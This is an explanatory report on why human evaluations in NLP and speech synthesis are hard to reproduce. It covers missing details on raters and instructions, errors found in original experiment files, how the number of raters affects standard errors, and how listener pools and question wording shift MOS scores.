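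In the workshop paper's appendix, none of the 24 experiments with a clear answer about training had held a training session, and 23 of the 24 with a clear answer about practice had given none. So when a paper in this group didn't mention training, there most likely wasn't any. This may not hold for human evaluation in general, because the researchers had excluded studies with highly specialised raters, who may be more likely to get training. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found some form of training reported for nearly a fifth of tasks.

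Every evaluation has some number of raters, so if the paper omits it and the author can't find it, that information is lost. After repeated exchanges with authors who wanted to help, the researchers still couldn't determine the number of raters for five of the 28 experiments, or the number of items for two.

Individual raters' workloads were hardest to establish for crowd workers. Of the 13 crowdsourced experiments, five had a fixed number of items per rater and four had a varying number. The researchers never found out whether the number varied in the other four, but they suspect it did.

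On instructions, the workshop paper's text and its appendix give rather different impressions. According to the text, about three quarters of the experiments provided "instructions and/or criterion definitions". The appendix separates the two:

| | Yes | No | Unclear or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Definitions of the criteria | 17 | 3 | 8 (4 not applicable, 4 unclear or mixed) |
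| Training | 0 | 24 | 4 |
| Practice session | 1 | 23 | 4 |

The two statements are compatible, because three quarters of 28 is 21, and between 17 and 25 experiments gave raters definitions, instructions or both. But definitions account for most of that total. Only eight experiments are known to have given instructions, and even if all five unclear cases did too, the total would be 13, which is fewer than half. The researchers counted instructions fairly strictly, leaving out basic directions for using the interface and any instructions they considered perfunctory. They say they found it very difficult to decide where to draw that line.

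The word "training" caused a similar problem. The appendix lists no experiment with a training session, but when the researchers sorted experiments for their own study, they put four in a group with both trained and expert raters. They presumably counted something else as training there, such as practice or detailed instructions.

For 26 of the 28 experiments, the researchers had to ask further questions after the first reply, usually over several rounds. Answers tended to raise more detailed questions, such as whether raters had seen the items in random order. Sometimes an author happened to mention an extra step that nobody would have thought to ask about, and the researchers had to change their plans for repeating the experiment. So even complete answers to a standard list of questions may leave out something that affected the ratings.

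### Experts and native speakers

Some "expert annotators" were graduate students or colleagues, whom authors often called "NLP experts". Belz and colleagues found no good rule for deciding who was an expert, so they counted raters as experts whenever the original authors did.

On that basis, 12 of the 28 experiments used experts. The experts were researchers in nine of these and linguists in two. Only one experiment used experts in the subject of the texts. Suppose the raters of the news summaries in the earlier example were doctoral students in NLP. They would know how summarization systems fail, and might spot an invented name that a newspaper reader would miss. But if the article were about monetary policy, they would be no better than other readers at judging whether the summary got the economics right.

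The large audits don't resolve this ambiguity. Kunilovskaya and colleagues' coding instructions for their language model put medical professionals, legal experts, trained linguists and NLP researchers in the highest category of expertise and students in a related field one level below, so a doctoral student in NLP could reasonably go in either.

Information about native language was even weaker. Two of the 28 experiments required native speakers, and 12 did not. Ten relied on where the raters were, usually through a platform's country filter, and the requirement was unknown for the other four. A filter for the United States could let through a non-native speaker who moved there last year and would shut out a native speaker living in Spain. Only one experiment's researchers said they had confirmed that their raters were native speakers. For the other experiments, the evidence was the raters'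 own word or their location.

That is probably good enough for many tasks, since a fluent second-language speaker can tell whether a summary contradicts an article. It is a weaker basis for judging whether a sentence sounds natural.

### Errors that appeared when the files were opened

From the fully described experiments, the researchers chose six that gave a balanced mix of rater numbers, task difficulty, and training or expertise. Preparing to rerun them meant going through the original files and code, and there they found six kinds of problem:

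- The paper gave wrong scores, which made systems look better or worse than they were.
- The total number of items in the paper did not match the files.
- The original researchers meant to shuffle the items but applied the shuffle wrongly.
- The paper stated that all raters did the same amount of work, when the files showed very different amounts.
- Only some raters faced attention checks, whose exact nature the authors could not explain. Raters who failed could not continue, but the ratings they had already given still counted.
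- The final scores came from one preferred rater instead of an average.

Belz and colleagues found problems in five of the six experiments. Reiter then wrote that a partner laboratory had discovered a flaw in the sixth. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, describe the problems in more detail and add a seventh experiment from outside the chosen six. They disguise which papers the examples come from, partly because naming authors who had cooperated could discourage others from cooperating, so outsiders can't judge for themselves how serious the flaws were.

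In one evaluation, raters marked factual errors in texts, and a program tallied the marks. The program recorded only one error per sentence, so if a sentence contained several, it kept only the last. A system that made several errors in one sentence would have scored better than it should have.

In another evaluation, raters had to score every sentence in a text by typing comma-separated scores into a single box. Observers saw people enter two scores for a text with three sentences, so nobody could be sure which score belonged to which sentence.

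In the seventh experiment, four people rated each sentence for fluency from 0 to 2, and the original researchers discarded ratings that were too far from the median. If the four ratings were 1, 1, 2 and 0, the median would be 1 and the typical distance from it would be 0.5. The researchers kept only ratings within one such distance of the median, so they would discard the 2 and the 0, leaving two raters who agree perfectly. The usual rule allows three times that distance and would keep all four ratings. Thomson and colleagues noticed the problem only because they could not reproduce the published results from the raw ratings.

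One publicly available script loaded one system's outputs twice and another's not at all. Its authors said they introduced the error while documenting their code, after the raters had done the task, so it probably never affected any ratings. Anyone who relied on the published script to repeat the experiment would still have run the wrong one.

Readers are unlikely to catch most of these errors from a paper alone. In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter points out that reviewers usually can't see the code, and that the best way to find faults in an interface is to use it. Detecting a wrong score requires the underlying data and time to check it. Readers can question a rule for discarding ratings only if the paper states it. At least one error was visible in the paper itself, which gave different percentages for the same system in its text and in a figure.

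Thomson and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Carlisle of trials submitted to the medical journal *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle identified flaws in 44% of the trials that had individual patient data available and in 2% of those that didn't. This comparison would exaggerate the value of the data if the journal had mostly seen such data for trials that already looked suspicious. Even so, a gap that wide suggests that many flaws go unnoticed when readers see only a summary.

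Two of the ReproHum errors also affect how to read the audits, because a paper that gives a false number of items, or wrongly says that everyone did equal work, would still get full credit for reporting. In one of the disguised cases, the paper stated that the raters saw 50 inputs in each of two conditions, when there were 25 in each. A reader who calculated other quantities from that number would get them wrong, even though the description looked complete.

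All six experiments had flaws, but six is a small sample. If only 60% of all such experiments were flawed, all six would still have flaws about one time in twenty. The flaws also ranged widely in importance. One was a failure to remove crowd workers' ID numbers from published data, which breaches their privacy but doesn't change any score.

The authors who replied were also self-selected. Reiter thinks they probably care more about their research than those who didn't reply, in which case the others' experiments would be at least as bad. That is plausible, but nobody has examined those experiments.

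The problems were serious enough that the researchers changed the project's design. They had planned to compare each original result with new ones. Instead, they decided to correct and standardise the evaluations first, then have two laboratories run each one and compare their results with each other.

### What researchers say about their own work

ReproHum's papers all date from 2022 or earlier. ACL has since adopted a checklist for authors, and practice may have changed. However, Mei and colleagues still found instructions in only about half of papers from 2024 and 2025. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 researchers in NLP and machine learning in 2022 and another 149 in 2024.

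Of the 2024 group, 108 had carried out a human evaluation in the previous five years, and 36 of those had tried to recreate one, their own or someone else's. (The share is two thirds in the paper's text, but one third in its chart and a footnote.) The most common difficulty was getting full details of the original, which 26 of the 36 had trouble with. It was also the most common in 2022, for 19 of 28. In the 2024 group, 22 of the 36 could not recreate some of the original conditions at all.

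Researchers in other kinds of research often have trouble contacting authors too. In the 2024 survey, 54 of the 120 people who had tried to recreate any part of somebody else's work (45%) had difficulty communicating with the original authors. The figure was 53% in 2022, but the survey found no statistically significant change in the answers to any single question about reproducibility.

Researchers can also have trouble recreating their own work. Of the 82 who had tried, 15 had trouble obtaining code, data or other materials, and 13 had trouble communicating with former team members. Some wrote that they struggled to remember how their code worked.

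Two thirds of the researchers (99 of 149) nevertheless said they always or frequently make full details of their human evaluations available, including the interface and the instructions. 57% agreed that others could easily recreate their work without contacting them. These answers are hard to reconcile with the results of Belz and colleagues, who could find both the outputs and the interface for only one paper in 20.

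Part of the gap may come from who took the survey. Thomson and colleagues note that people interested in reproducibility were probably more inclined to respond, and they may well share more than most. The question about sharing also went to all 149 respondents, including the 41 who had not run a human evaluation in five years. The statement about recreating work covered every kind of research, and rerunning a program from public code may be much easier than repeating a study with people.

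But respondents also seem to overstate what they do. Of the 108 who had run human evaluations, 60% said they always or frequently run one when they report automatic scores. In a review of recent ACL papers that Thomson and colleagues cite, only 21 of the 115 papers with any evaluation included a human one. A researcher who sincerely believes that a paper contains the full details may never have watched a stranger try to use it.

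## What cannot be calculated when the number of raters is missing

When a paper omits the number of raters and its authors don't reply, a reader can't judge from the published numbers how far to trust a result, even if the paper gives the number of items and the total number of ratings. Authors seldom provide this assessment themselves, since only 9% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed report statistical metrics.

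### Why "600 ratings" is not enough

Suppose raters compare two summaries of a news article, one from a new system and one from another system, and record how many points better the new system's summary is, using a negative number if it is worse. The paper reports three ratings for each of 200 pairs, 600 ratings in all, and an average lead of 0.25 points for the new system. Those ratings could have come from three people who each rated all 200 pairs or from sixty people who each rated ten.

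If the researchers repeated the study with new raters and new articles, the average would change. The size of the change depends on three sources of variation:

variance of the average gap = a/R + b/I + c/N

Here R is the number of raters, I the number of items and N the number of ratings. The value a measures how much raters differ in their preference between the systems; some may like the new system's longer sentences, for example. The value b measures how much items differ, since the new system may do better on sport than on politics, and c is the remaining noise, such as lapses of attention. A rater's general leniency doesn't appear because it raises both systems' scores equally, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

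The formula is a version of one in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) for psychology experiments in which a sample of people respond to a sample of things. It assumes that every rater gives the same number of ratings and every item receives the same number.

Take the invented values a = 0.09, b = 0.36 and c = 0.64. With three raters, the variance is

0.09/3 + 0.36/200 + 0.64/600 = 0.0300 + 0.0018 + 0.0011 = 0.0329

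The square root, 0.18, is the standard error, roughly how far the average is likely to be from the average that unlimited raters and articles would give. With sixty raters the first term falls to 0.0015, the total to 0.0044 and the standard error to 0.07. The table shows four designs that fit the published description.

| Raters | Pairs rated by each | Standard error | Lead of 0.25, in standard errors |
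|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.18 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 30 | 0.09 | 2.9 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.07 | 3.8 |

By the usual rule of thumb, a lead of about two standard errors is good evidence of a real difference. The lead is therefore convincing with sixty raters but could easily be chance with three. Having the same three people rate more articles would barely help, because even with unlimited articles the first term would keep the standard error at 0.17.

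Researchers have to estimate *a* from the raters they have, and the two-standard-error rule assumes that this estimate is good. With only three raters, the lead has to reach about four standard errors, or 0.7 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, shows how poor such estimates can be. In its simulated data, the estimated variance in severity among three models is 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

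The number of raters isn't always enough to calculate the standard error. If one of the sixty raters had given half the ratings and the other 59 had shared the rest, the rater term would be about as large as with four raters who shared the work equally, and the standard error would be 0.16. The number of items matters too. If the sixty raters had given their 600 ratings to only twenty pairs of summaries, the standard error would be 0.14.

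### How much raters differ in practice

A real evaluation shows that the invented value of a is not extreme. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers of Bangla rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. In a standard test on the raters' averaged scores, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were significant. When the researchers treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, none of the 28 was significant.

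The published figures imply that a is about 0.14 for the gap between two models. With three raters, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.21, while the best and worst models were only 0.34 points apart. Some of the disagreement came from raters' different preferences for length. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, and another gave nothing extra. Leaving out one rater changed the winner in two of the three cases, and one model ranged from first place to last.

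Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliable ranking would take 27 raters, and that with only three, no number of sentences would be enough. Even 27 may be too few, because raters' disagreements about the models were large enough to explain all the differences in the models' averages, and there may be no real difference to find. The researchers also acknowledge that estimates from three people of similar age and education are imprecise.

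Some papers publish a "rater variance" that measures how much raters differ in leniency, not a. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on teams using generative AI, the variance in leniency among four raters was 1.089, more than half the total variance. In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), it was only 0.0014, compared with 2.80 for the remaining error. Readers cannot calculate a from either figure, because equally lenient raters can still prefer different systems.

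Leniency matters if different people rate each system. Suppose three raters judged one system and three others judged the second. Leniency alone would give a standard error of 0.85 points with raters like those in *Too Late to Prune*, and 0.03 with raters like those in the programming study. A paper should therefore state whether the same people rated both systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) simulated repeated evaluations of translation systems and strongly recommend that the same rater judge every system's output for a given input.

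### Which raters the claim is about

Researchers can drop the first term, a/R, if their claim concerns only the people who did the rating. Suppose a newspaper has three editors who approve every summary, and it wants to know only which system those three prefer. The standard error then falls to 0.05, and the same lead of 0.25 is 4.7 standard errors instead of 1.4.

Statisticians call the raters a fixed factor if the conclusion is only about those raters, and a random factor if they are a sample of people who might have taken part. With sixty raters the choice matters little, because the lead is 4.7 standard errors if they are fixed and 3.8 if they are random. With three raters, the result depends on it.

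A sentence such as "human raters preferred our system" sounds like a claim about people in general, but the analysis behind it often supports only a claim about the raters in the study. Sadab and Sakhawat say the usual practice in NLP is to average the raters' scores and then test the difference across items, which treats the raters as fixed. Judd and colleagues warn that ignoring a random factor leads researchers to report effects that may not reappear with new samples.

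Kishore writes, "Reports should state which claim is made." In that tutorial's simulated data, treating the three models as fixed raises the reliability of the scores from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new ratings. Readers need to know the claim to interpret either number. They also need to know how the researchers recruited the raters, because three doctoral students from one laboratory are a poor sample of newspaper readers, whichever formula they use.

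With a small panel, researchers can also repeat the analysis, leaving out one rater at a time. The main comparison in *Too Late to Prune* held up whichever of the four raters the researchers left out. This shows that the result didn't depend on any one rater, though it doesn't prove that other raters would agree.

### Other calculations that need the counts

If a paper omits the number of ratings per item, a reader may not know whether anyone could have measured inter-rater agreement. The number of raters also affects what an agreement figure means. From the same ratings, Sadab and Sakhawat report agreement of 0.12 for a single rater and 0.28 for the average of three. A reader who sees only "agreement was 0.28" can't convert it to the single-rater figure without knowing the number of raters. *How Far Are We?* (2026), a comparison of language models with human experts in mathematical modelling,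 gives the formula for single-rater agreement, which includes both the number of raters and the number of items.

A significance test must account for which ratings came from the same person. *ScholarEval* (2025), a study of systems that assess research ideas, avoided an ordinary t-test because each expert had contributed several ideas and some experts might rate consistently higher than others.

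Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured what happens when a test ignores who gave each rating. They used datasets that identify each rater to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses changed at random. In one dataset, 123 people rated 350 conversations for safety. When the simulation compared the models' accuracy using 5,000 ratings and ignored who gave them, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were equally good) was 0.019. It rose to 0.045 when the simulation kept each person's ratings together.

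In another dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of twenty. An analysis that ignored the batches could detect a difference in accuracy with 500 ratings, but one that accounted for them needed 2,500, the smallest sufficient number among those tested.

A power analysis estimates how likely an experiment is to detect a real difference, and it needs a value for every quantity in its formula. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card et al. (2020) tried to do this for typical human evaluations in NLP. In their sample from a 2019 conference, 34% of experiments did not report the number of ratings per item, 28% did not report the number of raters, and 7% did not report the number of items. Papers also rarely reported how much raters varied, so the researchers had to borrow values from a few large datasets.

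In the more variable of their two scenarios, three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. With their values, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, or nearly 0.3 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and most of it comes from the rater term. The same design did better in their low-variance scenario but still could not reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale.

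Shimorina and Belz included a question about statistical power in their 2021 form, but power analyses are still so rare that someone planning a new study has little guidance. General advice also conflicts. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, find that as many as 100 ratings per item can be better.

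Riley and colleagues ranked translation systems by the average scores of trained professionals, while Homan and colleagues compared models' responses with people's varied opinions on matters such as offensiveness. Which advice suits a new task depends on how much raters and items vary. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) illustrates the trade-off between raters and items. With two human raters, a writing test reached its target reliability with two prompts per task type, but with one rater it needed at least four prompts.

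A pooled analysis, which combines several studies, also depends on how precise each one is. Analysts normally weight studies in inverse proportion to their variance, so the study with sixty raters should count about 7.5 times as much as the one with three. If the larger panel found a lead of 0.05 points and the smaller one a lead of 0.25, the combined lead is 0.07 with these weights, but 0.15 if both studies count equally. Card and colleagues used the number of items to represent sample size in their pooled analysis because papers reported it most often, but by that measure these two studies are the same size.

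### Whether raw ratings could replace the counts

For the calculations in this section, publishing every rating with an anonymous rater label, such as R1 or R2, would mostly replace the need to describe all this in the text. A reader could count the raters and items, calculate workloads, estimate a, b and c when the design allows it, measure agreement, and run a test under either claim about the raters. Card and colleagues recommended sharing anonymised raw data for human evaluations.

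Riley and colleagues collected and released nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments by professional translators. Because they knew who had given each rating, they could simulate study designs they had never run, including ones in which some raters did far more work than others.

Pandita and colleagues note that public datasets often leave out identifiers showing which ratings came from the same person. Without them, a reader could have all 600 ratings and still not know whether they came from three people or sixty.

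A file that identifies raters only by codes such as R2 doesn't show whether R2 was an author, a native speaker or an expert, or what instructions R2 received. It may also omit raters whom the researchers dropped. If the raters were three colleagues, readers may be able to identify them despite the codes, so some researchers will have good reason not to publish the file.

The counts therefore still belong in the text. "Sixty raters, ten pairs each" takes five words and lets readers check the file against the paper. That check would have exposed some of the errors the ReproHum researchers found. If researchers can't release the ratings, they can at least report each rater's average gap between the new and old systems when the panel is small. Average gaps of 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26 give an overall lead of 0.25 points, and so do gaps of 0.75, 0.10 and −0.10. In the second case, most of the lead comes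 from one rater, and another prefers the old system.

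## Listening tests that changed one detail at a time

Even a paper that gives the number of raters doesn't show how a different kind of rater would have judged the outputs, or how people would have answered a different question. To find out, researchers have to collect new ratings of the same outputs and change something about the raters or their instructions. Speech researchers have done this most directly, using the mean opinion score (MOS). In a MOS test, listeners rate one clip at a time, usually from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the ratings.

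In *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023) first checked which details were missing from 80 speech-synthesis papers with mean opinion score (MOS) tests from Interspeech 2022, a major speech conference. None gave enough detail for someone else to run the same test.

| Detail | Papers that omit it (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Clips per listener | 72 |
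| Where the listeners lived | 71 |
| How the researchers screened listeners or handled invalid answers | 68 |
| Recruitment platform | 62 |
| Instructions | 51 |
| Listeners per clip | 51 |
| Whether listeners were native speakers | 49 (61.3%) |
| Number of listeners | About a third |
| Number of clips | 22 |

A missing platform may be harmless, as in the text papers, but missing instructions are harder to excuse. Many papers state only that the researchers ran a mean opinion score (MOS) test, but researchers run these tests in different ways. Nine of the 80 papers used half-point steps, although the recommended scale has whole points. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed papers from 2021 and 2022 and found that most omitted the scale labels, the step size and the instructions. Often they couldn't tell whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall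 quality. A recording of a real person on a bad phone line could score high on naturalness and low on overall quality.

### Twelve tests of the same clips

To find out whether such details matter, Chiang and colleagues had three text-to-speech systems, FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS, read the same 50 sentences aloud. With a human recording of each sentence, that made 200 clips. They evened out the volume because loudness can affect naturalness ratings, as *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns.

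They then ran a series of MOS tests on these clips. Nine people rated each clip in every test, so each score in the table below averages 450 ratings. Except where the table gives another wording, they asked raters how natural, meaning human-sounding, the recording was, and briefly described each point on the scale, from "very unnatural" to "completely natural".

| Listeners and wording | FastSpeech2 | Tacotron2 | VITS | Human |
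|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, no requirements | 3.70 | 3.62 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Mechanical Turk, good work record | 3.70 | 3.61 | 3.74 | 3.74 |
| Mechanical Turk, passed a listening test | 3.17 | 3.51 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Mechanical Turk, USA | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.87 |
| Mechanical Turk, UK | 2.64 | 2.87 | 3.17 | 3.71 |
| Mechanical Turk, India | 3.58 | 3.62 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Students at the researchers' university | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.46 | 3.76 |
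| Prolific, USA | 2.81 | 3.02 | 3.12 | 4.12 |
| Prolific, USA, native speakers: usual wording | 3.06 | 3.23 | 3.14 | 3.96 |
| The same, with one-word scale labels | 3.11 | 3.16 | 3.40 | 4.28 |
| The same, asked about distortion | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.98 | 4.57 |
| The same, with a list of things to consider | 2.96 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 3.89 |

Accepting only workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%, a common filter, barely changed the scores. The researchers then gave 90 workers who met these criteria a listening test of ten pairs, each with one human and one synthetic clip, and asked which sounded more natural. More than half did not consistently prefer the human recordings.

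When the researchers admitted only the 29 workers who had picked the human clip more than seven times out of ten, the scores spread out. The human recordings' lead over the weakest system grew from 0.13 points to 0.99, and Tacotron2 went from just behind FastSpeech2 to well ahead of it. The selection explains part of this, because the workers who passed had already shown that they preferred human speech. FastSpeech2 also appeared in four of the ten pairs and the other systems in three each, so the screening test slightly favoured listeners who notice FastSpeech2's faults.

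The country tests kept the work-record filter and varied the country where the workers lived. British workers scored FastSpeech2 1.09 points lower than Americans did, Tacotron2 0.86 lower and VITS 0.62 lower, but the human recordings only 0.16 lower. If British workers were just stricter in general, all four scores would have been lower by similar amounts. Chiang and colleagues suggest that regional differences in English, Americans' tolerance of unnatural speech or different headphones may explain the gap.

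In the platform test, Americans on Prolific gave the three systems scores between 2.81 and 3.12, much closer to the British workers' scores than to those of Americans on Mechanical Turk. Another possible explanation, then, is that the American workers on Mechanical Turk listened less carefully than the British ones. The paper doesn't state how many people took the British test. The design allowed anything from nine people who rated every clip to 90 who rated twenty each, so a few strict listeners could have had a large influence on the scores.

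Comparing the platforms also meant changing the number of listeners. Ninety people took part on Mechanical Turk, nine on Prolific and 90 at the university, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the platform. The students also differed from the Americans in being 18 to 28 years old and having Chinese as their first language, but they ranked the systems in the same order as the Prolific listeners.

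To test wording, the researchers used separate groups of native English speakers on Prolific. VITS ranked first when listeners saw only one-word labels or judged distortion, second with the usual wording, and last when listeners had a list of things to consider: fluency, prosody (rhythm and stress), intonation, distortion and noise. Listeners who saw only the labels later said they had considered mostly the same things. They took 32 minutes on average, and those with the list took 52, so the list may have made people listen harder but not for different things.

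Asking about distortion changes the criterion. A voice with a clean sound but odd intonation should score well for distortion and badly for naturalness. VITS's lead on this question therefore doesn't contradict its lower rank elsewhere, but readers of a paper that reported only "MOS: 3.98" couldn't tell which criterion the raters had used. The one-word version also differs in more than one respect, because the paper prints 1 as "poor" and 2 as "bad", the reverse of the other versions.

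### Which changes are larger than chance

The 95% margins on these scores run from 0.07 to 0.12 points. The paper calls them widths, but they are about the right size for a margin on either side of a score based on 450 ratings. Many of the changes in rank therefore mean little. VITS is last by only 0.01 points (2.95 against 2.96), and FastSpeech2's two leads over Tacotron2, 0.08 and 0.09 points, are also within the margins.

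Even these margins are probably too narrow. The margins for the nine people on Prolific are slightly smaller than those for the 90 students, which suggests that the calculation ignored who gave each rating. In *MOS vs. AB*, Camp, Kenter and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters by rerunning a collection of Google's crowdsourced listening tests within about a year, with the same clips and questions. By the usual formula, a repeated MOS should have differed from the original by 0.024 points on average. The actual difference was 0.068, or 2.83 times as much. When they kept each listener's ratings together in the calculation, the predicted difference rose to 0.069.

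Finkelstein, Camp and Clark (2023) write in *Importance of Human Factors in Text-To-Speech Evaluations* that the standard interval also misses changes in each rater's behaviour over time.

Multiplying a margin of 0.10 by 2.83 gives 0.28, so two scores from separate tests would have to differ by about 0.4 points to be clearly distinct. The gaps between British and American scores exceed this threshold for all three systems but not for human recordings. VITS's rise from 3.14 to 3.98 when listeners judged distortion also exceeds it. The correction is rough because the factor depends on the number of listeners and how many clips each one rates. It also applies less to gaps between systems within one test, where leniency cancels out.

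Two of the Prolific tests in the table were nearly the same. Both used Americans and the usual wording, though the paper mentions a requirement to be a native speaker for only one of them. FastSpeech2 scored 2.81 in one and 3.06 in the other, and the winner changed from VITS to Tacotron2. Replacing one group of nine people with another may therefore be enough to change the winner, and the smaller differences between wordings could also come from the groups. Only the question about distortion gave VITS a lead (0.78 points over Tacotron2) far beyond anything in the two similar tests.

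Chiang and colleagues conclude that their tests produced at least three rankings, which is true if the systems are ranked by average score. But VITS came first in ten of the twelve tests and never trailed by more than 0.15 points. No system was well ahead of another in one test and well behind it in a different one. FastSpeech2 and Tacotron2 were likely to score close together anyway, since both used the same software to turn their output into sound.

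The tests provide much stronger evidence about the gap between a system and human speech. Mechanical Turk workers with good records gave VITS and the human recordings the same score, 3.74. Americans on Prolific rated VITS a full point lower than the human recordings. Researchers who ran only the Mechanical Turk test could have reported that their system matched human speech, and readers could not have told from the two averages that the result depended on the choice of raters.

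Equal scores can mean that a system is excellent or that the listeners didn't notice the differences. A reader can tell which only if the paper describes the listener screening or shows that the same listeners gave lower scores to obviously worse clips. Reporting the number of listeners would help less, because a thousand inattentive people would also give equal scores.

The experiment can't show which group of listeners was right. Chiang and colleagues deliberately did not assume a correct ranking, so they advise researchers to report every detail but don't say how to run a better test. Listeners who pass a screening test are better at hearing faults, but a company choosing a voice for its phone line may care more about what its ordinary customers notice.

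### Tests on newer systems

FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS are old by 2026 standards. Later studies have also varied the question or the listeners, and they mostly find that scores and the gaps between systems change more than rankings do.

*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) randomly assigned listeners recruited on Prolific to judge either which of two voices sounded more human or which they preferred in conversation. After exclusions, 229 people in the main study answered the first question and 226 the second. Both groups judged the same 720 comparisons, with nine to eleven people from each group judging each one. The two groups' answers diverged. Because assignment was random, differences between the people in each group are unlikely to explain this. A paper that reports only that "listeners preferred" a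 voice therefore leaves out the exact question they were asked, which can affect the result.

In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2026) tested four wordings of a question with 320 listeners. Forty native English speakers and 40 native Japanese speakers answered each version. The clips were English sentences read by 20 Japanese learners and four Americans. Each was either a cleaned-up recording or a copy that one of three programs had taken apart and rebuilt, which kept the speaker's accent but could damage the sound.

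The table gives the scores for the Japanese speakers, comparing the cleaned-up recordings with copies from WORLD, the program that generally did worst.

| Listeners rated how ... it sounds | English listeners: recording | English listeners: WORLD | Japanese listeners: recording | Japanese listeners: WORLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural | 2.75 | 2.44 | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| human-like | 2.89 | 2.32 | 3.65 | 3.06 |
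| natural as native speech | 2.51 | 2.22 | 2.78 | 2.70 |
| natural as non-native speech | 2.91 | 2.50 | 3.10 | 2.97 |

The recordings scored higher than WORLD in every row, and the order of the four versions stayed much the same. But among Japanese listeners, the gap between the recordings and WORLD was 0.59 points when they judged human-likeness and only 0.08 when they judged the clips as native speech. Researchers who had used only the native-speech wording with Japanese listeners might have concluded that WORLD barely degraded the recordings.

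Japanese listeners also gave Japanese-accented speech higher scores than English speakers did, by 0.58 points for the recordings under the plain wording. Both groups scored the American recordings almost equally (4.23 and 4.28), so the Japanese listeners weren't more generous in general. Onda and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the accent helped the Japanese listeners distinguish it from faults in the software. That fits the results, but the researchers recruited the English speakers on Prolific and the Japanese speakers on Lancers, a Japanese platform, so language and platform changed together here too.

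The choice of wording would matter even more in a comparison of systems with different accents. The American speakers scored 1.40 points higher than the Japanese speakers when Japanese listeners rated the recordings as native speech, but only 0.44 points higher when the listeners rated them as non-native speech. A system with a strong accent could therefore score far below another system under one wording and close to it under the other, with the same sound quality.

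*Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) compared platforms using MUSHRA tests, in which listeners compare several versions of the same clip, including the hidden original and a deliberately poor copy. The researchers tested four codecs (programs that compress speech), two of them based on AI, with in-house experts and with workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific. All three groups ranked the codecs in the same order, and the order held when the researchers repeated the crowdsourced tests months later.

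The scores themselves still depended on the platform. Prolific workers' scores were close to the experts', while Mechanical Turk workers' scores were further away, especially for codecs of medium quality. Stable results also took about 25 responses per clip on Mechanical Turk, but only about 15 on Prolific. Again, the platform wasn't the only difference. The researchers required Prolific workers to report that English was their first language and that they had no hearing difficulties, but didn't require this on Mechanical Turk.

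The method probably helped the groups agree on the ranking, because listeners could compare the versions directly and the researchers removed anyone who too often rated the poor copy above the original. A MOS test of similar systems with unscreened listeners lacks both safeguards.

Other researchers have compared groups of listeners within a single test, which is weaker evidence than an experiment because the groups may differ in other ways. In *CodecMOS-Accent*, Huang, Sanders and Cooper (2026) had 25 people rate 24 recent speech systems that reproduced speakers with ten English accents. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent gave an average naturalness score of 3.62, compared with 3.49 from the others. But 19 of the 25 listeners were American, so the same-accent scores came mostly from Americans rating American voices. The researchers suggest that the systems may simply be better at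 those voices. For human recordings, the difference in naturalness scores was not statistically significant.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether listeners with different accents ranked the systems alike. The average rank correlation for naturalness, where 1 means an identical order, ranged from 0.52 for Welsh speakers to 0.90 for South African speakers. These averages probably overstate the agreement, because they include only pairs of listener groups whose correlation was statistically significant. The groups were also very small, and one had only a single Scottish listener.

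The listeners' gender seems to matter less. *MOS-Bias* (Ren, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that men rated a large collection of clips from older systems 2.99 on average, and women rated them 2.89. The gap was 0.17 points for the worst clips and 0.03 for the best. Leaving out the listeners' gender therefore makes a paper's scores uncertain by about a tenth of a point, and by less when the same people rate every system. The paper's very small p-values overstate the evidence because the tests treat more than 39,000 ratings as independent.

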